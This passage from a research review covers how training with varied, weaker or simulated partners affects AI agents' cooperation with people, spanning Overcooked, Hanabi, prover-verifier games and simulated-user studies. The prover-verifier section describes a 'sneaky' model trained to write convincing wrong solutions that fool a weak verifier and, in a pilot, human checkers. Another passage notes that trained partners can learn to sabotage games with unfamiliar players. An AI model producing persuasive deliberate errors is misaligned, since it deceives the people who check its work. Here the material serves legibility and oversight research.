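standard deviations. The weaker partners made a difference of 0.95 standard deviations ($t=14.4$). By the same calculation, the full method's advantage was 0.81 over self-play and 0.52 over training with a clone. On this estimate, practising with 32 finished players prepared an agent for people no better than practising with itself.

The experiment removed the untrained and half-trained versions together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. An untrained partner seldom does anything useful, so the agent trained with partners of varied skill must have done most of the work itself to deliver 8.6 dishes with such a partner. The agent trained only with finished players delivered just one. Learning to work alone helps in Overcooked when a person is slow or standing still, but it would help much less in tandem training, where the junior takes about half the steps.

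So the result is good evidence that training with weaker partners can make an agent more useful to people, but weaker evidence that it teaches the agent to leave work that others can continue. Forced Coordination, the kitchen in which neither player can serve a soup alone, is a better test of the second claim. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored about as well there as the other teams, or better, but people sometimes preferred a different agent.

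### Searching for difficult partners

With a fixed pool, the agent may spend much of its practice on partners it already handles well. The search that Chaudhary and colleagues added to GAMMA avoids this by looking for partners the agent handles badly. Earlier researchers had tried training partners directly to do well with copies of themselves and badly with others. Such partners can learn to identify a copy by a pattern of moves, then sabotage the game with anyone who doesn't respond correctly. Chaudhary and colleagues prevent this by freezing the GAMMA model after it has learned from cooperative games, so the search can choose among the styles the model already contains but can't teach it to sabotage.

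They also tried searching only for partners with whom the agent scored badly, ignoring how well each partner did with a copy of itself. The search kept selecting from a small group of useless partners, and the resulting agent did worse with a model cloned from human play. This doesn't contradict the finding about weaker partners, because untrained agents made up only a third of the pool in Fictitious Co-Play. It suggests that an agent also needs partners from whom it can learn to cooperate.

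The 40 people in the human trial each played one round with each of six agents: the new agent, GAMMA, a clone-trained agent, one trained with Fictitious Co-Play, and two trained with pools of partners designed for greater variety. Partners in one pool were rewarded for varied actions, and those in the other for being incompatible with one another. In Multi-strategy Counter, the new agent outscored the Fictitious Co-Play agent and both agents trained with the more varied pools. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with the varied-action pool did about as well as the new agent and GAMMA, and Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score. People rated the new agent as fairly adaptable, more so in the harder kitchen, but about as frustrating as the others.

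### Varying the kitchens as well

Zhang and colleagues, who trained their agent in varied kitchens, also gave it partners of varied skill. They trained six partners by self-play in the same kinds of kitchen and kept early, middle and late versions of each. The final agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later. To do this well, it had to anticipate its partner's next action.

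In the human study, the new agent outscored five others. One had trained with Fictitious Co-Play, one with the varied-action pool, and one with the incompatible partners. The fourth had been rewarded for identifying its partner, and the fifth had trained by self-play in varied kitchens. People found the new agent more adaptable, less frustrating, and less likely to get in the way than these agents. The comparison did not include GAMMA or the method that searches for difficult partners.

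This agent also adjusts to its partner's skill during a game. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it is holding an onion, and the nearer pot needs two more onions while the farther pot needs one. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, presumably because it can rely on the partner to bring the last onion. With a less trained partner, it tends to complete the soup in the farther pot itself. Similarly, which of two chess moves is better can depend on who has to follow them up.

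Zhang and colleagues could also estimate the partner's stage of training from the agent's internal activity, and the estimate became more accurate as the game went on. When they applied the same method to games with people, the participants it classed as late-stage reported the most Overcooked experience on average, though the relationship was loose.

It is unclear how much of the agent's success with people came from varied partners. The researchers scored each pool of partners on how differently its members acted in the same situations, with higher scores meaning more variety. Their own pool scored about 0.25 in Coordination Ring and 0.33 in Counter Circuit, while the pools of three rival methods scored between 0.37 and 0.49. By this measure, the most successful agent had the least varied pool in both kitchens where people played. The varied kitchens or the prediction task may have mattered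 more. Without the prediction task, the agents did worse with other artificial agents, but the researchers did not test that version with people.

### Partners who want tomato soup

All these pools consist of partners trained to maximise the game's score, and the weaker ones are just worse at it. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, point out that a person may have other preferences, which such a pool doesn't prepare an agent for.

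Their example is a kitchen where players can make soup from three onions or from three tomatoes, which are farther away. Onion soup earns more points for the time spent, so every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup, and so did the agent trained with them. If a person prefers tomatoes and starts filling a pot with them, this agent adds onions. The mixed soup is worthless, so the person's work is wasted. Adding more half-trained partners would probably not help, because they are learning to make onion soup too.

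Yu and colleagues' remedy is to give each training partner a hidden reward of its own. The reward depends on events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. If $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has just happened, the hidden reward at that step is

$$R_w=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k,$$

where $w_k$ is a randomly chosen weight for each event. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes learns to handle them even when this lowers the score. Each such partner trains beside another agent that still pursues the ordinary score.

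Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers counted how often each partner caused each event and selected the partners whose counts differed most. These made up half of a pool of 36. The other half were trained for the ordinary score, with a bonus for varied actions. The final agent trained with the whole pool to maximise the ordinary score.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can produce it. A random search over a short list of events may still miss the preferences people actually have, and the designer has to decide which events to include. The proof also doesn't cover people who change their behaviour in response to the agent.

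The new agent averaged 277.9 points when paired with a hand-written program that only put tomatoes in pots. Three agents whose training partners all pursued the ordinary score averaged between 15.6 and 23.3 with the same program. The program was not in the training pool, but it showed the kind of preference the method was meant to handle.

The advantage was smaller with people. Yu and colleagues divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, and they preferred the new agent by a clear margin. They then played for the highest score. The agents did about equally well in the two simplest kitchens, but the new one did better in Counter Circuit, where it passed more onions across the counter. In Many Orders, teams with the new agent averaged 382.5 points, 18 to 21% more than teams with the other agents.

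In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, only the new agent ever added a tomato to a pot that already held some, which it did 1.4 times per game on average. When people chose onions, its teams scored about as well as the other agents' teams, so learning to accommodate people who preferred tomatoes did not obviously make it worse with onions. In Many Orders, its gain seems to have come instead from taking far more soups from the middle pot, which the other agents mostly ignored. Practice with unusual partners may therefore have taught it useful tactics as well as how to accommodate such partners.

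### Whether people like these partners

How much people like an agent doesn't depend only on its score. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the jointly trained population ($p=0.003$), even though teams with either agent delivered about the same number of dishes.

The card game Hanabi provides stronger evidence of this difference between scores and ratings. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues paired people with two agents, one that followed hand-written rules and one that had learned to play, without telling them which was which. People generally viewed the learned agent negatively, although their scores with the two agents were not statistically different. The learned agent was trained with other-play, which doesn't teach agents the conventions people use.

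Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, followed this up with 241 people and eight kinds of agent, including one that moved at random. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and rated them on teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding. The researchers added up the answers to get a teamwork rating, then compared it with the score the person and agent had reached and with measures taken from games between AI agents. Without the random agent, some of the correlations were:

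| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with its own copy | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with unrelated AI agents | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's action is related to the other's next action | 0.33 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows it could play | −0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 means the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The two measures at 0.30 and 0.33 account for about 9% and 11%. Even the order of these measures is uncertain, because all of them except the score with the person have only one value per kind of agent. Those correlations therefore depend on only seven agents and could be quite different with another seven.

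Obvious mistakes seem to have annoyed people. Participants could press a button when their partner made a questionable move. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent already showed that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent's teamwork rating would fall by 9 points out of 35 if it discarded a playable card in an additional 1% of its actions. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this in more than about 0.5% of its actions, so the estimate extends beyond the data. Agents that made more of these mistakes may also have differed in other ways that people disliked.

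One of the agents had trained with varied partners, in a way that resembles Fictitious Co-Play. It averaged 16.1 points out of 25 with unrelated AI agents, close to the best score in the group, but people gave it low ratings for teamwork. People gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, which teaches an agent to base its moves on the information in the game instead of on private conventions. People can therefore like learned agents, but an agent's success with a range of artificial partners does not reliably predict that people will like it.

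A move that looks like a mistake can be a sensible adaptation, as when the chess engines built for a weak partner play second-best moves. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that look irrational to people, or explaining such moves in advance. Training agents to avoid them might discourage some of the adaptations that tandem training is meant to produce.

How the work is divided may also affect what people think of a partner. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) studied which agents people preferred in a game where the person and the agent had separate scores. People tended to choose agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded being behind the agent more than being ahead of it. An agent that compensates for a weak partner by doing everything itself might therefore be unpopular even if it raises the team's score.

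Ratings are hard to compare across these studies because the researchers asked different questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops and validates standard questionnaires. Its data come from 409 people in three studies, including 94 who played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent, and an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. If later trials used the same questionnaires, they could show whether one training method produces more popular partners than another.

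### Which studies isolate skill

The Overcooked studies changed different parts of training. The table gives the most informative comparison from each, with two from the first study:

| Study | Change in training | People | Score with people | Ratings by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | Weaker versions added to a pool of finished players | 114 | Higher, by roughly 0.95 standard deviations | Preferred |
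| Strouse and colleagues | Varied pool instead of one clone | 114 | Higher, by roughly 0.52 standard deviations | Narrowly preferred |
| Yu and colleagues | Partners with hidden preferences added | 60 | Similar in the two simplest kitchens; 18–21% higher in Many Orders | Preferred |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Search for difficult partners instead of a random choice of styles | 40 | No significant change in Counter Circuit; 38% higher in Multi-strategy Counter | About equally frustrating |
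| Zhang and colleagues | Varied partners, varied kitchens and a prediction task | 73 | Higher than five other agents | More adaptable and less frustrating |

Only the first comparison comes close to isolating partner skill, because both agents trained with partners from the same kind of self-play. The second changes skill, conventions and resemblance to people together. Yu and colleagues changed the goals of half the partners, and Chaudhary and colleagues changed how often the agent trained with each style of partner. Both changes may also have affected the partners' skill. Zhang and colleagues combined three changes, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of skill alone.

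A useful next experiment would be to remove only the untrained partners from Fictitious Co-Play and keep the half-trained ones, which can do part of the job. If an agent trained this way still did well with people in Forced Coordination, its success would be harder to attribute to working alone.

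## People using language models trained with weaker checkers or simulated users

People who use a language model have to read what it writes, whereas people can play Overcooked well with an agent without reading its reasoning. Researchers have trained language models with two kinds of stand-in for human readers: weaker models that check finished solutions, and models that simulate users in conversation. In trials, training with a weak checker made solutions easier for people to check. Training with simulated users has also helped people with writing tasks, but the benefit seems to depend on the simulator.

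### Training with a weak checker

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a much weaker one (the verifier) estimates whether they are correct. Anil and colleagues proposed the idea in 2021. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used it at OpenAI to train models on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is right, which differs from the predictability that Jiao and colleagues measured.

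Kirchner and colleagues wanted two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a similar prover could write. Teaching the verifier soundness required persuasive mistakes, so they instructed the prover to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role, it was supposed to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, convincing incorrect ones.

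Training went in rounds:

1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in both roles by reinforcement learning against that verifier.
3. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, then start again with fresh copies of both models.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. Let $s$ be 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and $-1$ if it doesn't. The most successful version of the reward was

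$$R=\begin{cases}s\,V' & \text{if } V'>0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A helpful prover gains from a convincing correct solution and loses from a convincing wrong one. An unconvincing solution earns $-1$ even if it is right, so the prover has no incentive to produce correct reasoning that the verifier can't recognise.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), shows how the sneaky prover's mistakes changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. After one round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then calculated five times nine as 36. After three rounds, it gave Shawna's age as 15 and her father's as 75. Its multiplication was now correct, but it had misread the question.

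### How well people could check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to reach correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. The contractors took longer to judge these solutions, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors as with less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end they did about as well as with the starting model,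 which had learned from human-written derivations and solved far fewer problems.

Length may explain part of the contrast. A person with 45 seconds may not finish reading a solution that works out the same problem three times, even if each version is clear. The choice of problems could also have made the prover trained for correctness look worse. The study used only problems for which a prover had produced both correct and incorrect solutions, and the better the prover, the harder those problems are likely to be. The helpful prover had also improved at mathematics, so this selection makes its result more impressive, if anything.

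The evidence on deception is weaker. In a pilot with ten people, participants caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they may have learned or tired along the way, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The pilot also tested solutions from a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, and people's accuracy on those did not change significantly from round to round.

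The size of the verifier also mattered. The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues think these failures may have real causes but can't rule out poorly chosen settings. If the same holds for juniors, the copy of the senior used in the competition mathematics experiments may be too close to the senior in ability to be the best partner. This needs its own test, because collaborating is different from checking.

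### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover improved only half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively. This loss is called the legibility tax. Tandem training caused no similar loss in competition mathematics, but the methods have not been compared on the same problems with the same models.

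Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated how much accuracy a model must lose to make its solutions easy to check, because the same text had to serve as both the prover's working and its explanation. They suggested training one model to solve problems and another to turn the solver's working into a readable justification. Kim and Lee built such a system, in which a translator rewrites a finished solution so that a weak verifier can check it, and earns a reward only if it keeps the solver's answer.

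With small models on grade-school problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, the solver with its translator 56.9%, and an ordinary prover trained in a prover-verifier game 22.3%. This supports the claim that separating the two jobs can remove the tax, but it probably exaggerates the size of the tax, because the ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

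*Neural Interactive Proofs* reports that the protocol Kirchner and colleagues took from Anil and colleagues has important theoretical limitations. This objection concerns what the protocol can guarantee and doesn't change the contractors' results.

A translator would not replace tandem training, because it starts only after the solver has finished, and a partner who has to take over halfway needs usable work before then. The translation may also show that an answer is right without showing how the solver found it.

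### Checking a solution and continuing one

For a finished solution $z$ to a problem $x$, a verifier does its job if its estimate $v(x,z)$ is close to 1 when $z$ is correct and close to 0 when it isn't. A junior that takes over an unfinished solution $h$ for good does its job if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{junior}}(\cdot\mid h)}[r(y)],$$

its chance of reaching the right answer from there, is high. Jiao and colleagues treat training for these two abilities as complementary, and it's easy to find text that passes one test and fails the other.

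Suppose the task is to write 8,051 as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The senior starts from the fact that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, so it equals $90^2-7^2$, which is $(90-7)(90+7)$, or $83\times97$. A verifier that can't factor a difference of squares can still multiply 83 by 97 and accept the solution. But if the senior hands over after writing "8,051 is 49 less than 8,100", a junior that can't factor a difference of squares gets no help from the remark and has to search for factors by trial and error.

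A junior can sometimes finish a solution that it can't check. If a page of dense working ends with "so $n=12$, and the answer is twice $n$", almost any junior can double 12, but it may be unable to tell whether 12 is right. Frequent handoffs make such a page less likely, because the junior has to write about half of it. If there is only one handoff, near the end, the joint reward gives the senior no reason to make the page readable.

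The two methods also differ in how they can go wrong. A verifier's score is part of the reward, so a prover can raise its reward by fooling the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues retrained the verifier every round because a fixed one would be easy to fool. A tandem junior can stay frozen without this risk, since a program checks the pair's final answer and persuasive writing can't change the result. But tandem training has no sneaky senior, so it doesn't test whether a junior or a person would notice deliberate mistakes. The contractors' results are therefore more relevant to an overseer than a high handoff score is, though they are little evidence of whether a collaborator could finish the work.

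### Rehearsing a conversation with a simulated user

When people use a chatbot, control passes back and forth with every message. An answer can look good by itself but still send the rest of the conversation in the wrong direction. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used conversations with a simulated user to train an assistant to consider how its answers affect what follows.

The simulator was GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, with instructions to play a user who has a particular goal. The assistant, built from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, could see only the conversation. To evaluate a possible reply $m$ to the conversation so far, $h$, the researchers let the simulator and the assistant continue for a few more turns. They did this several times and averaged the results:

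$$\text{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(\cdot\mid h,m)}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big],$$

where $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is a simulated continuation. The reward for the whole conversation was

$$R^*=S-\min(\lambda N,1)+E.$$

$S$ measures success at the task, such as whether code passes its tests. $N$ is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $E$ is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Reinforcement learning then made replies with higher averages more likely. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

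In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes it at once but also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The trained model first asks about details such as which splitting tool to use. A reward for immediate helpfulness gives the first reply a higher score, but a reward based on simulated conversations gives the second a higher score because it leads to working code.

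In the human study, 201 people recruited online wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model told to ask questions, or the trained one. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns. Training raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people using the trained assistant spent 10.4% less time than those using the original model and 15.6% less than those using the one told to ask questions. Of the people who used the trained assistant, 56.9% rated their document between 9 and 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original. Some complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given.

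The time savings are more reliable than the quality ratings, because participants rated their own documents and may have rated them higher after a pleasant conversation. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the simulator and how much from the reward, because neither of the other assistants had any extra training. A model trained on the same tasks without a simulated user might have shown some of the same gains.

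The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, is probably more capable than the assistant, whereas the junior in the main tandem experiments is the weaker model. This study concerns practice with a partner who knows something the assistant doesn't, in this case the user's goal.

### Does the simulator have to resemble people?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) made a comparison missing from the Overcooked research. They trained several copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulated user. All the simulators in the main comparison came from the same larger model. One was told to play a user, and another was also given a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient one. A third was trained on what real users wrote in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations.

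Two AI judges scored each simulated conversation. The researchers then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests with checklists for a good answer. They also had 283 people each work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at every turn. A win rate of 50% means the trained assistant did as well as the assistant before training.

| Simulated user in training | Judges' score with role-playing user | Judges' score with fine-tuned user | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
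|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing with personalities | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the basic role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people could not tell the trained assistant from the original. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat both the original (95% confidence interval for the win rate 54.3% to 61.8%) and the assistant trained with the role-playing user (win rate 57.3%, interval 53.4% to 61.1%). Proxy tests in Overcooked were misleading in a similar way.

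When Suh and colleagues used newer and larger models to role-play the user, the resulting assistants did not improve significantly. Size did help when the simulators were fine-tuned. The assistant trained with the largest fine-tuned simulator beat the original on WildBench 75.0% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the one trained with the smallest. In tandem training, a more capable junior might likewise be no more like a human partner unless it has learned from human work.

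These results seem to conflict with the human study of CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing simulator but found a benefit. Suh and colleagues used a similar protocol and similar writing tasks, but different assistants, simulators and rewards. CollabLLM's reward, for example, penalised long conversations, and a choice between two replies on a screen can't measure time saved. A role-playing simulator may therefore be enough with a suitable reward, since the comparison by Suh and colleagues shows only that it wasn't enough with theirs.

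The benefit of the fine-tuned simulator also depended on the task. On WildBench's creative writing tasks, the assistant trained with it met a share of checklist items 12.9 percentage points higher than the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding, where Suh and colleagues suggest that success depends mostly on the assistant's own problem-solving. It might depend more on the person if they had to finish the calculation.

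### How far simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users tend to be too easy to work with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, and compared them with 31 simulators talking to the same AI agent. The simulators gave complete information early, rarely seemed unsure, and changed course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulators than with people.

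To compare behaviour, the researchers measured how often something happened with people, $H$, and with a simulator, $M$, and calculated

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times100.$$

If people complained in 10% of conversations and a simulator in 5%, the score would be about 67. Each simulator's total, out of 100, averaged these scores with measures of task success and of how the simulators rated the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators.

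The behaviour scores compare group averages, so a simulator could score well even if it behaved the same way every time. The people were also playing customers from written instructions, which probably made them more cooperative than customers with a real problem. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) looks at the whole range of behaviour instead. It reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, and takes a first step towards narrowing it by combining pairs of simulators with different strengths.

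Fine-tuning on real conversations does not guarantee realism either. UserLM-8B, an earlier model trained on WildChat in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' simulator, scored only 62.0 in the customer-service study, well below several ordinary models that were only role-playing. It is a smaller model, and WildChat's conversations are of a different kind from those in the study. A simulator, or a junior, may therefore need to learn from people doing the task it will be used for. Kulveit and colleagues recommend screening quickly with simulated people, then testing with real participants before deployment.

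### A person in the junior's place

None of these trials had a person take over a half-finished solution and finish it correctly, which would be the human counterpart of a tandem handoff. The contractors judged complete solutions. In the writing studies, people took turns with the assistant, but they mainly supplied information and reacted to drafts.

The experiment would be simple to set up. Researchers could take the two seniors from the competition mathematics experiments, one trained alone and one in tandem, and cut off their solutions to the same problems at the same points. People would see one of the two partial solutions, or neither, and try to solve the problem within a time limit. Comparing their results with those of the group that saw neither would show how much each senior helped. Finishing times would show whether one senior's work was easier to continue, even when people reached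 the right answer from both.

Size would be the difficulty. If people succeeded about half the time, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between the two seniors at the usual 5% level, each group would need about

$$n\approx\frac{3.9}{d^2}$$

independent attempts. A difference of 10 percentage points would take about 390 attempts per group. With the language-model junior, the tandem senior's advantage was only 2.3 points, and a difference that small would take about 7,400 per group. Kirchner and colleagues collected more judgments than the two groups would need together, but theirs took at most 45 seconds each, and a competition problem can take a person an hour. A first trial would do better to use easier problems and a junior that differs more from the senior, where the effect of tandem training may be large enough to see.
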